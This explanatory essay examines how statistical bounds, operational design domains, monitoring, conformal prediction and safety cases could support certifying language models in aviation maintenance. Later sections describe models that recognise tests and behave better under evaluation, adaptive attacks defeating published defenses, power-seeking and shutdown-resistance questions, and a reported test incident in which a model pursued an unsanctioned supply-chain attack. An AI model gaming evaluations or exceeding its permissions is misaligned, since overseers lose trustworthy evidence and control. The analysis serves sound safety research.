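A shift can matter a lot even when people try to avoid one. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. By comparison, Hoeffding's margin for the 50,000 original ImageNet test images is only 0.55 points at δ = 5%. The researchers found little evidence that years of reuse had made the old test sets too easy, since models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones.

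In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the ImageNet drop to noise in the selection of the new images, which made them harder than intended. They estimated that this left only 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained. The practical problem is no smaller, because a careful team tried to reproduce a known distribution and missed it, and accuracy fell by more than ten points.

Language models can be sensitive to small changes too. In 2025 Kaixuan Huang and colleagues rewrote 279 difficult mathematics problems so that they looked similar but needed a different method to solve. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 16 percentage points fewer of the new problems than of the originals, and a Gemini 2.0 model solved 13 points fewer. Similar wording therefore does not guarantee similar performance. The figures cannot be used to predict the loss that an applicant would see in service, because these models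 are now old and the researchers chose the changes to be hard.

A shift can also come from the people who use a model. In a study released in 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave language models ten descriptions of medical problems. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public using the same models on the same descriptions identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Users often left out important details, and some received a correct suggestion but did not adopt it. Testing the models on complete, well-written descriptions was therefore a poor guide to their performance in ordinary use. The sorter could have the same problem if engineers tested it on reports that a clerk had tidied up and then used it on mechanics' raw notes.

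### The stated domain and the evidence for it

EASA tries to close the gap by having the applicant describe the operating conditions in an operational design domain (ODD) and then show that the data match them. The ODD lists the operating parameters "together with the range and distribution" in which the component should work. For the sorter, the parameters could include aircraft type, the part concerned, and the language and length of the report. Subject-matter experts then check whether the list and the ranges are correct and complete.

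A list of ranges is much easier to write than a distribution. An applicant can state that reports will be in English and between 10 and 500 words long, but this allows any mix of faults, and bounds on the average error depend on the mix. The list may also omit a parameter that matters. EASA uses the term "novelty" for data that fit the stated ODD but would fall outside it if the description were better. For example, mechanics might start dictating their reports, and the transcription software might turn "frayed" into "afraid" while every stated parameter stays in range.

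Under Objective DM-07, the applicant verifies that the data meet their requirements, which include completeness and representativeness. EASA calls this assessment a prerequisite for deriving generalization bounds. To check completeness, engineers can divide the ODD into cells and count the cases in each. Six parameters with ten ranges each give a million cells, so 10,000 reports would leave at least 99% of them empty. The method works for a few parameters and can reveal obvious omissions, but the cases in an occupied cell may not be typical.

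One such omission appears in the speech data for EASA's MLEAP project. According to slides from July 2024 (EASA, 2024), the transcription system had to handle French and Chinese accents. Of the five data sets listed, only Airbus's own recordings included Chinese accents, so a team with only the public data would have had no cases for part of its stated domain.

Representativeness means that the data follow the frequencies found in operation. This can conflict with completeness, which favors adding rare cases and thinning out common ones. A balanced test set gives the error for a stream of reports balanced in the same way. To get the error for the real stream, engineers have to weight the results by the real frequencies, which they may not know. EASA acknowledges that getting reliable information about these frequencies is one of the main difficulties.

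For single parameters, EASA suggests standard statistical tests, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If engineers use it to compare the lengths of 10,000 test reports with those of 10,000 recent ones, at the usual 5% level, it detects a difference only when the gap is more than 1.9 percentage points. A shift of 1 point would usually pass, although it could more than quadruple the limit on the sorter's error. Passing the test means that engineers found no large difference in length, but the distributions may still not be close enough for the bound.

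EASA warns that such parameters may be "too shallow" for images, since nobody can list every possible background. It suggests a *distribution discriminator*, a function that estimates the probability that a data set comes from the right distribution. Engineers check it on data sets they know to be inside or outside the distribution, so its reliability also depends on the quality of those examples.

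Galibert and colleagues tried many of these methods in MLEAP. They identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness, and no method they tested could isolate even a few of them. All the methods remained "fuzzy" and needed careful expert analysis, and none was sufficient alone. Results on tables and images were encouraging, but the methods gave no helpful results on numerical representations of speech, the tested data type closest to written reports. In its slides, EASA mentions a "notable lack of tools" designed for these checks.

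One method measures the similarity between individual cases in two data sets, such as the training and test sets. This can reveal a bad split. But the organization collected both sets from the same archive, so similarity between them gives no evidence about next year's data.

### Detecting inputs outside the domain

Because no data set covers everything, EASA also expects the system to detect inputs outside the ODD and respond safely. This is fairly simple for a few numerical parameters, but EASA acknowledges that it can be much more complicated for images and natural language.

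A detector can be part of the argument for a bound. Suppose that 2% of next year's urgent reports fall outside the domain, and that the sorter sends an engineer every report the detector flags. If the detector catches 90% of the urgent reports outside the domain, the rest, 0.2% of all urgent reports, go undetected. The sorter may miss all of them, so the limit on missed urgent reports is 98% × 0.29% + 0.2%, or 0.48%. This assumes that the urgent reports inside the domain still follow the test distribution.

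The 90% is the weakest number in this calculation. Engineers can measure it only on outside reports that they have collected or invented, and the next unfamiliar report may be of another kind. Detectors can also fail unexpectedly. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained generative models on CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles and found that the models gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 pictures, so a detector that rejected improbable images would have accepted the house numbers.

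A detector that examines one report at a time also cannot detect that a familiar kind of report has become ten times as common. EASA's Objective EXP-05 covers this in principle, because it calls for monitoring both the range and the distribution of the inputs. Checking the distribution requires many reports, so any warning comes after the sorter has processed them.

### Monitoring in service

Under Objectives SA-02 and SA-03, the applicant records data in service and sets thresholds and evaluation periods to check that the design assumptions still hold. EASA mentions distribution shift as one thing to look for. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask applicants in early discussions how they will detect and manage "data drift" after deployment. The paper does not specify how much drift is acceptable.

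Of these measures, only monitoring with labels observes the sorter's error in operation. It can detect changes that don't alter the text of the reports, such as the new rule about hairline cracks. However, it is slow and laborious. With 200 urgent reports a month and a true error of 0.29%, the organization expects fewer than two misses in three months. If it raises an alarm at five misses, the probability of a false alarm is about 3%. If the true error rises to 1%, the alarm sounds within three months about 71% of the time, but the sorter misfiles about six urgent reports on average in that time. To count the misses, engineers have to reread about 29,400 reports that the sorter filed as routine.

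They could reread only a sample, which would be less work but would take longer to reveal a problem. Either way, they get a new test-set bound for the period that has just ended. Using it for the next period again requires an assumption about shift, but that assumption has to hold for only a few months instead of several years.

### Whether a general-purpose model has an ODD

All these methods assume that the applicant can describe the operating conditions, which is doubtful for a general-purpose language model. Its input can be any text that fits into its context window, and the distribution of inputs changes over time with who uses it and for what. EASA suggests asking applicants for the boundaries of the intended domain and what the system should not be used for. The provider of a public chatbot could answer with a usage policy, but users can still enter text that the policy prohibits.

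The provider could draw a random sample of last week's requests, grade the answers and calculate a valid test-set bound. With enough traffic, it could repeat this every week. But next week's requests depend partly on the model. Users may ask a harder question after getting a good answer to a simple one, or rephrase a request after a refusal. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this effect *performative prediction* in 2020. In their framework, the relevant error is the model's error on the distribution that its own deployment produces, which nobody can sample before deployment. A model that behaves differently when tested would add a further gap between test error and error in use, even if the requests stayed the same.

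Some users also search for failures, and a limit on the average error offers little protection against them. If a model fails on 0.1% of random requests, someone who tries 3,000 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, and can then repeat it. That person's later requests may all cause failures. Their distribution would then have a total variation distance of at least 0.999 from the test distribution and a density ratio of at least 1,000, so either correction gives a limit of about 100% on the error rate.

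Attackers usually do better than random guessing. In October 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defenses against attacks on language models. For most of these defenses, the published success rate for attackers was near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original results may have been accurate for the attacks used in those tests, but the adapted attacks came from a different distribution.

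The usual reply is that the ODD belongs to a deployment, not to the underlying model. The 7-billion-parameter model could write poems, but the sorter receives only defect reports and returns one of two labels. The organization can restrict the inputs further by accepting only reports from one form, in English, about two aircraft types, and sending everything else to an engineer. EASA allows a component's ODD to be narrower than the operating domain of the system around it. The users are a known group of crews and mechanics, and the organization can freeze both the model and its prompt.

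Developers in aviation already propose narrow systems of this kind. Ryan reports that the ten finalists in EASA's first AI competition, held in September 2026, included one system that analyzes aviation safety reports and another that helps engineers with certification.

This reply is convincing for the sorter, but a narrow deployment still has problems. The form has a free-text field, and mechanics may learn which words ground an aircraft and avoid them when a flight is already late. This is a milder version of users searching for failures, and the organization would have to look for it by rereading routine reports from late flights. Restricting the domain also leaves engineers to read the excluded reports themselves, which would be 2,000 a month if the two aircraft types account for 80% of the 10,000 monthly reports.

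## What can be bounded when the output is open-ended

The sorter returns one of two labels, so anyone who knows the right labels can count its failures. Suppose the invented maintenance organization also uses its 7-billion-parameter model to write repair advice. A mechanic describes a defect, and the model replies with a page of likely causes, checks and steps. A later version carries out whole tasks. It looks up the aircraft's history, orders parts, books hangar space and drafts the work record.

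A test-set bound still works for open-ended outputs, because it needs only a loss between 0 and 1 for each case and independent cases from one distribution. But the applicant now has to decide what counts as a failure, who judges it, what one case is and where the cases come from.

### Setting up the test

The loss could be 1 if the advice contains any false statement and 0 otherwise. Long answers would then fail more often than short ones, and a wrong page number would count as much as a wrong torque setting. If the loss were the share of statements that are false, an answer with one deadly error among 20 statements would have a loss of only 0.05. The organization could also ask an engineer whether a mechanic who followed the advice would leave the aircraft safe. This option is closest to what the safety assessment needs, but it takes the most time and judgment.

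Some losses have a floor that no model can get below. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) treats a prompt as a compressed description of what the user needs, and proves that errors are unavoidable when prompts carry too little information to tell different needs apart. In the paper's example, a patient reports pain on a scale from 1 to 10, so severities within the same tenth of the range look alike, and more training data cannot recover the difference. Two mechanics who both write "pump noisy" may likewise be dealing with different faults. If engineers score the advice against the faults the mechanics eventually found, some answers will be wrong however large or good the model is. Adding a photograph or a sound recording to the prompt might lower this floor.

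The scorer can be an engineer, a program that compares the advice with a reference answer, or another language model acting as a judge. The PAC-Bayes certificates of Lamb and colleagues cover a judge only when it scores the outputs of one fixed model, so if the organization updates the advice model, the judge needs a new certificate too.

One sample should be one request with one answer. The model draws its words at random, so the quality of its answer to the same request may vary. The bound then covers the randomness in both the choice of requests and the model's answers. The sentences of an answer are not separate samples, because ten of them may rest on the same mistaken diagnosis. When the model carries out tasks, one sample is a whole task, from the request to the finished record.

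The test requests should follow the same distribution as the requests mechanics will really send, including vague ones and follow-up questions. Suppose the organization draws 2,000 of last quarter's requests at random, has the frozen model answer each one, and engineers judge 10 answers unsafe. The exact 95% upper limit on the share of unsafe answers is then 0.85%. This limit applies to that model with that prompt and those sampling settings, to requests from the same distribution, and to failures as these engineers judge them.

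### Returning several answers

A test-set bound measures a system's failure rate, while *conformal prediction* adjusts the system's output to meet a failure rate chosen in advance. For a classifier, this means returning several labels when the model's confidence is low. Nobody can list every page of repair advice a model could write, so the method has to be adapted for text.

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, let a model write up to 20 answers to each request. Their procedure discards an answer that closely resembles an earlier one or that the model rates as improbable, and it stops once a confidence score for the whole set passes a threshold. Engineers choose these three cutoffs using a calibration set, a sample of requests for which they can tell whether an answer is acceptable. The guarantee is

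P( P(the set contains an acceptable answer) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is over new requests and the outer one is over calibration sets, so δ means the same as in EASA's formula. The calibration and new requests must all be i.i.d. draws from one distribution.

The calculation is the same binomial one used for test-set bounds. Suppose ε is 10%, and with one choice of cutoffs 80 of 1,000 calibration requests get no acceptable answer. If the true failure rate were 10%, the probability of 80 or fewer failures would be about 2%, so the choice passes at δ = 5%. If the engineers had tried ten choices and split δ equally among them, the threshold for each would be 0.5% and this choice would not pass. If no choice passes, the method returns nothing.

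Quach and colleagues tested the method on X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions. The average failure rate never exceeded the target. However, the method cannot reach every target, because sometimes none of the 20 answers is acceptable. If that happens for 8% of requests, no cutoffs can bring the failure rate below 8%. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) therefore gives a guarantee only for targets above a minimum risk level.

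The guarantee is also an average over requests, so easy ones can make up for hard ones. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) measures how often this happens. It divides the cases into groups, mostly by difficulty, and compares a single threshold for all cases with one that depends on features of the prompt. The table shows how often the set contained a correct answer.

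| Data | Target | All cases, single threshold | Worst group, single threshold | Worst group, changing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 90% | 90.2% | 57.4% | 88.7% |
| School mathematics | 95% | 95.1% | 79.9% | 88.5% |
| Trivia | 70% | 69.5% | 49.3% | 62.8% |
| Image captions | 97% | 95.6% | 85.2% | 93.2% |

The changing threshold helped in every case but brought no worst group up to the target. No method can guarantee coverage for every individual prompt without further assumptions, so Ye and colleagues guarantee it only on averages weighted by features they chose in advance. On the mathematics problems, a much simpler rule, returning only the answer that a separate verifier model rated best, did nearly as well. That answer was right 96.4% of the time overall and 86.5% in the worst group.

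A set of answers is useful only to someone who can recognize the right one. An experienced mechanic given four procedures may be able to pick the correct one, but a system that orders parts by itself has to act on one of them.

### Removing doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, make a single answer less specific until it is probably correct. They split it into separate claims, give each a confidence score, and delete those below a threshold. The scoring method that worked best was to have GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and count how many contained the claim.

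The threshold comes from a calibration set. Suppose engineers check every claim in the model's answers to 99 repair requests. For each answer, they find the lowest threshold at which all the remaining claims are right, even if the threshold rises further. They sort these 99 values and, for a target of 90%, use the 90th smallest. A new request would have its own such value, which is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible places in the order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the chosen threshold. In general,

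P(every remaining claim is supported by the reference) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the tolerated failure rate. The proof requires the calibration requests and the new request to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. This is slightly weaker than i.i.d. The failure rate α must also be at least 1/(n + 1), so a 99.9% guarantee takes at least 999 calibration requests.

The probability here is over both the calibration set and the new request. Some calibration sets give a threshold that is too low, and the formula has no separate δ to limit how often this happens. With 1,000 calibration requests and a target of 90%, about one calibration set in twenty would give a true success rate below 88.4%. Mohri and Hashimoto used only 50 questions from each data set, half of them for calibration, and the measured success rate had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

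After deletions that left about half the claims, the share of GPT-4's short biographies with no false claim rose from about 30% to 80%. The share of answers with no false claim also rose from 78% to 93% on questions from Google searches, and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems. GPT-4 is now old, and a better model would need fewer deletions, but the guarantee works the same way for any model.

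An answer with no claims left counts as correct, so the guarantee alone doesn't show that the answers are useful. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the method on models given reference documents and found that many answers came back empty at high targets. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the threshold to the prompt, which evens out the success rate across topics. But in its comparison, filtering still removed about 82% of the correct claims, nearly the same as with a single threshold.

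For repair advice, deleting claims can be dangerous. Suppose the model writes "Close the shutoff valve. Release the pressure in the line. Disconnect the hose." If the middle step has the lowest score, the filter deletes it. Everything that remains is in the manual, so the answer counts as correct, but a mechanic who follows it will open a pressurized line. The method misses this danger because it judges claims one at a time, and the safety of a procedure depends on all its steps. Engineers could calibrate on whether the shortened procedure is safe as a whole, but they would then have to check each answer at many thresholds instead of each claim once.

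The guarantee also depends on calibration data that match operation. If a new request comes from a shifted distribution, the guarantee weakens by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. *C-GRPO* (2026) extends this result to models still in training. When Chen and colleagues calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and used it on a smaller model's answers, the success rate could fall below the target, especially on mathematics. Changing the model behind the advice therefore calls for a new calibration, even if the mechanics' requests stay the same.

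### Why calibrated models make false statements

Filters remove false statements after the model has written them. Kalai and Vempala (2023) asked whether training could prevent such statements, and proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated model has to produce them.

Their result concerns arbitrary facts, which a model can learn only by seeing them. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) contrasts these with systematic facts, which follow from rules. The date a particular pump was replaced is arbitrary, while the sum of two part weights is systematic. The result also concerns *calibrated* models. When such a model gives statements a probability near q, about a fraction q of them are true.

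Suppose 20% of the pump replacements in the training text appear there exactly once. A method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised for wartime codebreaking, and that Good later applied to samples of species, uses such single occurrences. It estimates that about 20% of the replacements the model would meet in further text of the same kind are ones it has never seen. A calibrated model has to reserve about that much probability for them. But it cannot tell which of the countless plausible dates and pumps are the real ones, so nearly everything it writes with that probability is false. The result is roughly

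rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − error terms

Kalai and Vempala also constructed a calibrated model with a false-statement rate close to this limit, so the lower bound cannot be raised much in general. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of the bound becomes vacuous when the training text is large compared with the number of plausible unseen statements. An extra assumption about how evenly probability is spread over the unseen facts removes this dependence on their relative size.

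An applicant could not use the formula to predict a model's error rate. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) explains that the miscalibration term depends on the true distribution of facts, which is usually unknown. In the paper's experiments, rarer facts and better calibration were associated with more false statements, but the strength of the relation varied widely between models and data sets.

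The theorem leaves open whether a useful model has to be calibrated in this sense. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reply that a model can decline to answer, and that models guess because training and evaluation reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than a blank. If a wrong answer instead loses nine points, answering scores better on average only when the model is more than 90% confident. They recommend changing existing benchmarks to penalize wrong answers more than blanks, rather than adding more tests for false statements.

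Abstention avoids the lower bound but makes the upper bound harder to interpret. A model that answers one request in a hundred may have a very low error rate and still be useless. The organization should therefore report both the limit on the model's errors and how often the model answers. It should also decide beforehand whether the limit covers all requests or only the answered ones. If a model answers 500 of 2,000 requests and 10 of those answers are unsafe, the unsafe answers are 0.5% of requests but 2% of answers.

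### Forecasting rare failures

A test with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. If 1,000 requests produce no dangerous advice, the exact limit is 0.3%, which allows up to 300 dangerous answers in the next 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same requests by measuring how close each one came to causing a failure.

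They define a request's *elicitation probability* as the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. A request that produced a safe answer once may still have a probability of one in 10,000. Engineers can estimate it by drawing many answers, or calculate the probability of one particular bad answer directly from the model. The forecast then extrapolates the highest of these probabilities. With p as the elicitation probability and ψ = −ln(−ln p), the method assumes that for large ψ

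ln(share of requests with a score above ψ) = a·ψ + b

and fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. This straight line follows from extreme value theory for a wide range of distributions, though not for all of them.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies ln p by the same factor, where p is the elicitation probability of the riskiest request. Suppose that factor is two-thirds, and that p is one in a million for a set of 100 repair requests. The forecast for p is then one in 10,000 for 1,000 requests, 0.2% for 10,000, 1.7% for 100,000, and 6.5% for a million.

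Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic models from 2024, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten. About a third of the forecasts were too low and so understated the risk. The method was also fairly accurate for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, although a model's answers may not match its actions.

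These forecasts are not bounds, because they have no δ and nothing limits how wrong a single forecast can be. They assume that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution, and that senders do not adapt to the model's answers. They also assume that risk rises smoothly toward the worst requests. If the model gives dangerous advice only when a request contains one rare part number, the ten highest scores among 1,000 ordinary requests will probably give no sign of it.

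### Errors of the scorer

When engineers labeled reports for the sorter, a few wrong labels accounted for most of the limit. Open-ended answers are harder to label. Mohri and Hashimoto found extensive errors in earlier fact-checking by paid crowd workers, so they labeled all the claims themselves. In their X-ray experiment, Quach and colleagues counted a report as acceptable if a program extracted the same 14 labels from it as from a radiologist's report, so the guarantee covered agreement on those labels rather than the report's correctness.

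Suppose a language-model judge checks 3,000 pieces of repair advice and flags none as dangerous. The upper limit on the rate of flagged advice is then 0.1%, with 95% confidence. If the judge catches only half of all dangerous advice, the limit on dangerous advice is 0.2%. Engineers could show with 95% confidence that the judge catches at least 90% by testing it on 29 dangerous answers, provided it flags them all. But if one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, they would have to read about 29,000 answers to find 29, and they could then bound the rate of dangerous advice from their own reading, without the judge.

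They could instead write dangerous advice for the purpose, though invented errors may be easier to catch than real ones. Chen and colleagues made theirs hard to catch by having a language model replace up to half of the true claims with falsehoods that the tested model might plausibly have written. The share of fully correct answers dropped sharply below the target, because the scorers often could not distinguish the falsehoods from the true claims. Adding the same proportion of falsehoods to the calibration data restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty. Larger scorers were not reliably better. Small models that only check whether a document supports a claim matched or outperformed large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

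A certificate for the judge's average error would not help here, because it need not show that the judge catches any dangerous advice.

### Rare and severe harm

Whether a bound on the failure rate is good enough depends on how many times the model will be used. A model that fails once in a million requests will fail about a thousand times in a billion. The maintenance organization might handle 5,000 requests a year, so at that rate it would see one failure in 200 years on average. Establishing a limit of one in a million requires three million scored answers without a failure, which would take half a million hours at ten minutes per answer.

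A loss of 0 or 1 also counts all failures equally. The applicant could give worse failures a higher loss, but the usual bounds require a maximum loss, and their margin grows with it. Suppose the worst outcome counts as 10,000 ordinary mistakes. With 10,000 scored answers, Hoeffding's margin of 1.22% of the range equals 122 ordinary mistakes per answer, so the bound is useless. A separate limit for each kind of failure is more informative, but the test will usually have found no cases of the most serious kind, and the limit for that kind will then reflect only the size of the test.

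### Errors over many steps

If an agent makes a serious error in 0.1% of its steps, and errors are independent, it will make at least one in 63% of 1,000-step tasks. Reducing that to 1% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000 steps.

As with the camera frames, we can infer little about whole tasks from a per-step limit on errors unless the errors are independent, which they rarely are. The share of tasks containing an error could be as low as 0.1% if the errors all fell in the same few tasks, or as high as 100% if they were spread as widely as possible. An agent may also notice an error and correct it, such as by cancelling an order for the wrong seal.

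It also matters which steps are tested. Suppose engineers test the agent on single steps from records of tasks people carried out, checking what it would do next. In use, the agent's own mistakes will lead it into situations that never occurred in those records, such as a half-canceled order, and its error rate there may be much higher. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that the expected number of errors can then grow with the square of the number of steps. For a 30-step task and a measured error rate of 0.1%, that allows up to 0.9 expected errors per task, compared with 0.03 if the rate stayed constant.

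Treating the whole task, such as a complete landing approach, as one sample avoids both problems. But long tasks make this expensive, and the tests need either real aircraft records and suppliers, where mistakes have consequences, or simulated ones.

### Models that recognize a test

A simulation may also differ from real use in ways that the model can detect, such as an invented company name or an order system that never returns an error. All the bounds assume that the model behaves in the test as it would on the same kind of case in operation. An ordinary program cannot do otherwise, but a language model that detects the simulation might behave differently.

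Suppose a model recognizes 90% of test cases as tests and never fails on those. Its failure rate in testing is then a tenth of its rate in use, so a test result that limits the failure rate to 0.1% allows a rate of up to 1% in use. If the model recognizes every test case, testing puts no limit on its failure rate in use. Adding more test cases does not help, because they only make the estimate of the failure rate in testing more precise.

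Giving the model real access makes a test harder for it to recognize, but its failures can then do real harm. During a test by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, the model Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, one that reaches its victims through software they rely on. AISI examined why in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* in October 2026.

For repair advice, the organization can score a random sample of the answers that mechanics actually received. The model cannot recognize this as a test because the requests are ordinary ones. This method is harder to use for an agent that acts, because the first serious failure in the sample will have happened before anyone scores it.

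### Statistical guarantees, proofs and safety cases

For limited uses, these obstacles need not matter much. If the organization handles 5,000 requests a year and the upper bound on the rate of unsafe answers is 0.85%, it should expect at most about 42 unsafe answers a year. That may be acceptable if a licensed mechanic checks every answer against the manual and a bad one usually means an hour of lost work, because the harm from one failure is limited, the number of uses is known, and engineers learn of most errors soon enough to respond.

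A catastrophe has none of these features, so some researchers want a different kind of evidence. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. A proof can cover every input the world model allows, including those a random sample would miss. It can also hold for a system that behaves differently in tests than in use, because it doesn't rely on observing behavior.

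Critics doubt that anyone can write a sufficiently accurate world model. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols, and that the physical and social world is too complex to represent in the detail that strong guarantees would need. Making proofs easier to produce would not answer this objection. If engineers learn the world model from data, they also need evidence that it holds in operation, which brings back the problem of distribution shift. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the model to be imperfect. It can represent uncertainty and allow for a wide range of outcomes, but a model that allows for too many will rule out every useful action.

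The strength of the objection depends on the specification. The organization could prove that its agent's software never releases an aircraft while an urgent defect is open in the database, because that statement concerns only records and code. To prove that a repair is safe, it would need to model metal fatigue, the mechanic's work and whether the record matches the aircraft. Test results and inspections will probably remain the main evidence for that claim.

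Many researchers therefore favor a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by several kinds of evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described how developers could argue that a system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the system would behave well even if it could cause one. A statistical bound can support parts of such a case, for example by putting an upper limit on how often a control fails on a specified set of attacks. Jones and colleagues see a similar role for their forecasts. Engineers can also search for inputs that cause failures, but a search may find cases too rare to matter and miss others that do. Forecasts and searches rest on different assumptions about how failures generalize, so Jones and colleagues expect that weighing one against the other will lead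 to better decisions.

Combining evidence helps most when the sources can fail separately. Suppose the organization relies on a test of the advice model, a language-model judge that reads each answer, and a final inspection of the repair. If the advice model and the judge were built from the same pretrained model, the judge may approve a wrong procedure that the advice model recommends. If the inspector uses a checklist that the advice model wrote, the inspection may miss the error too.
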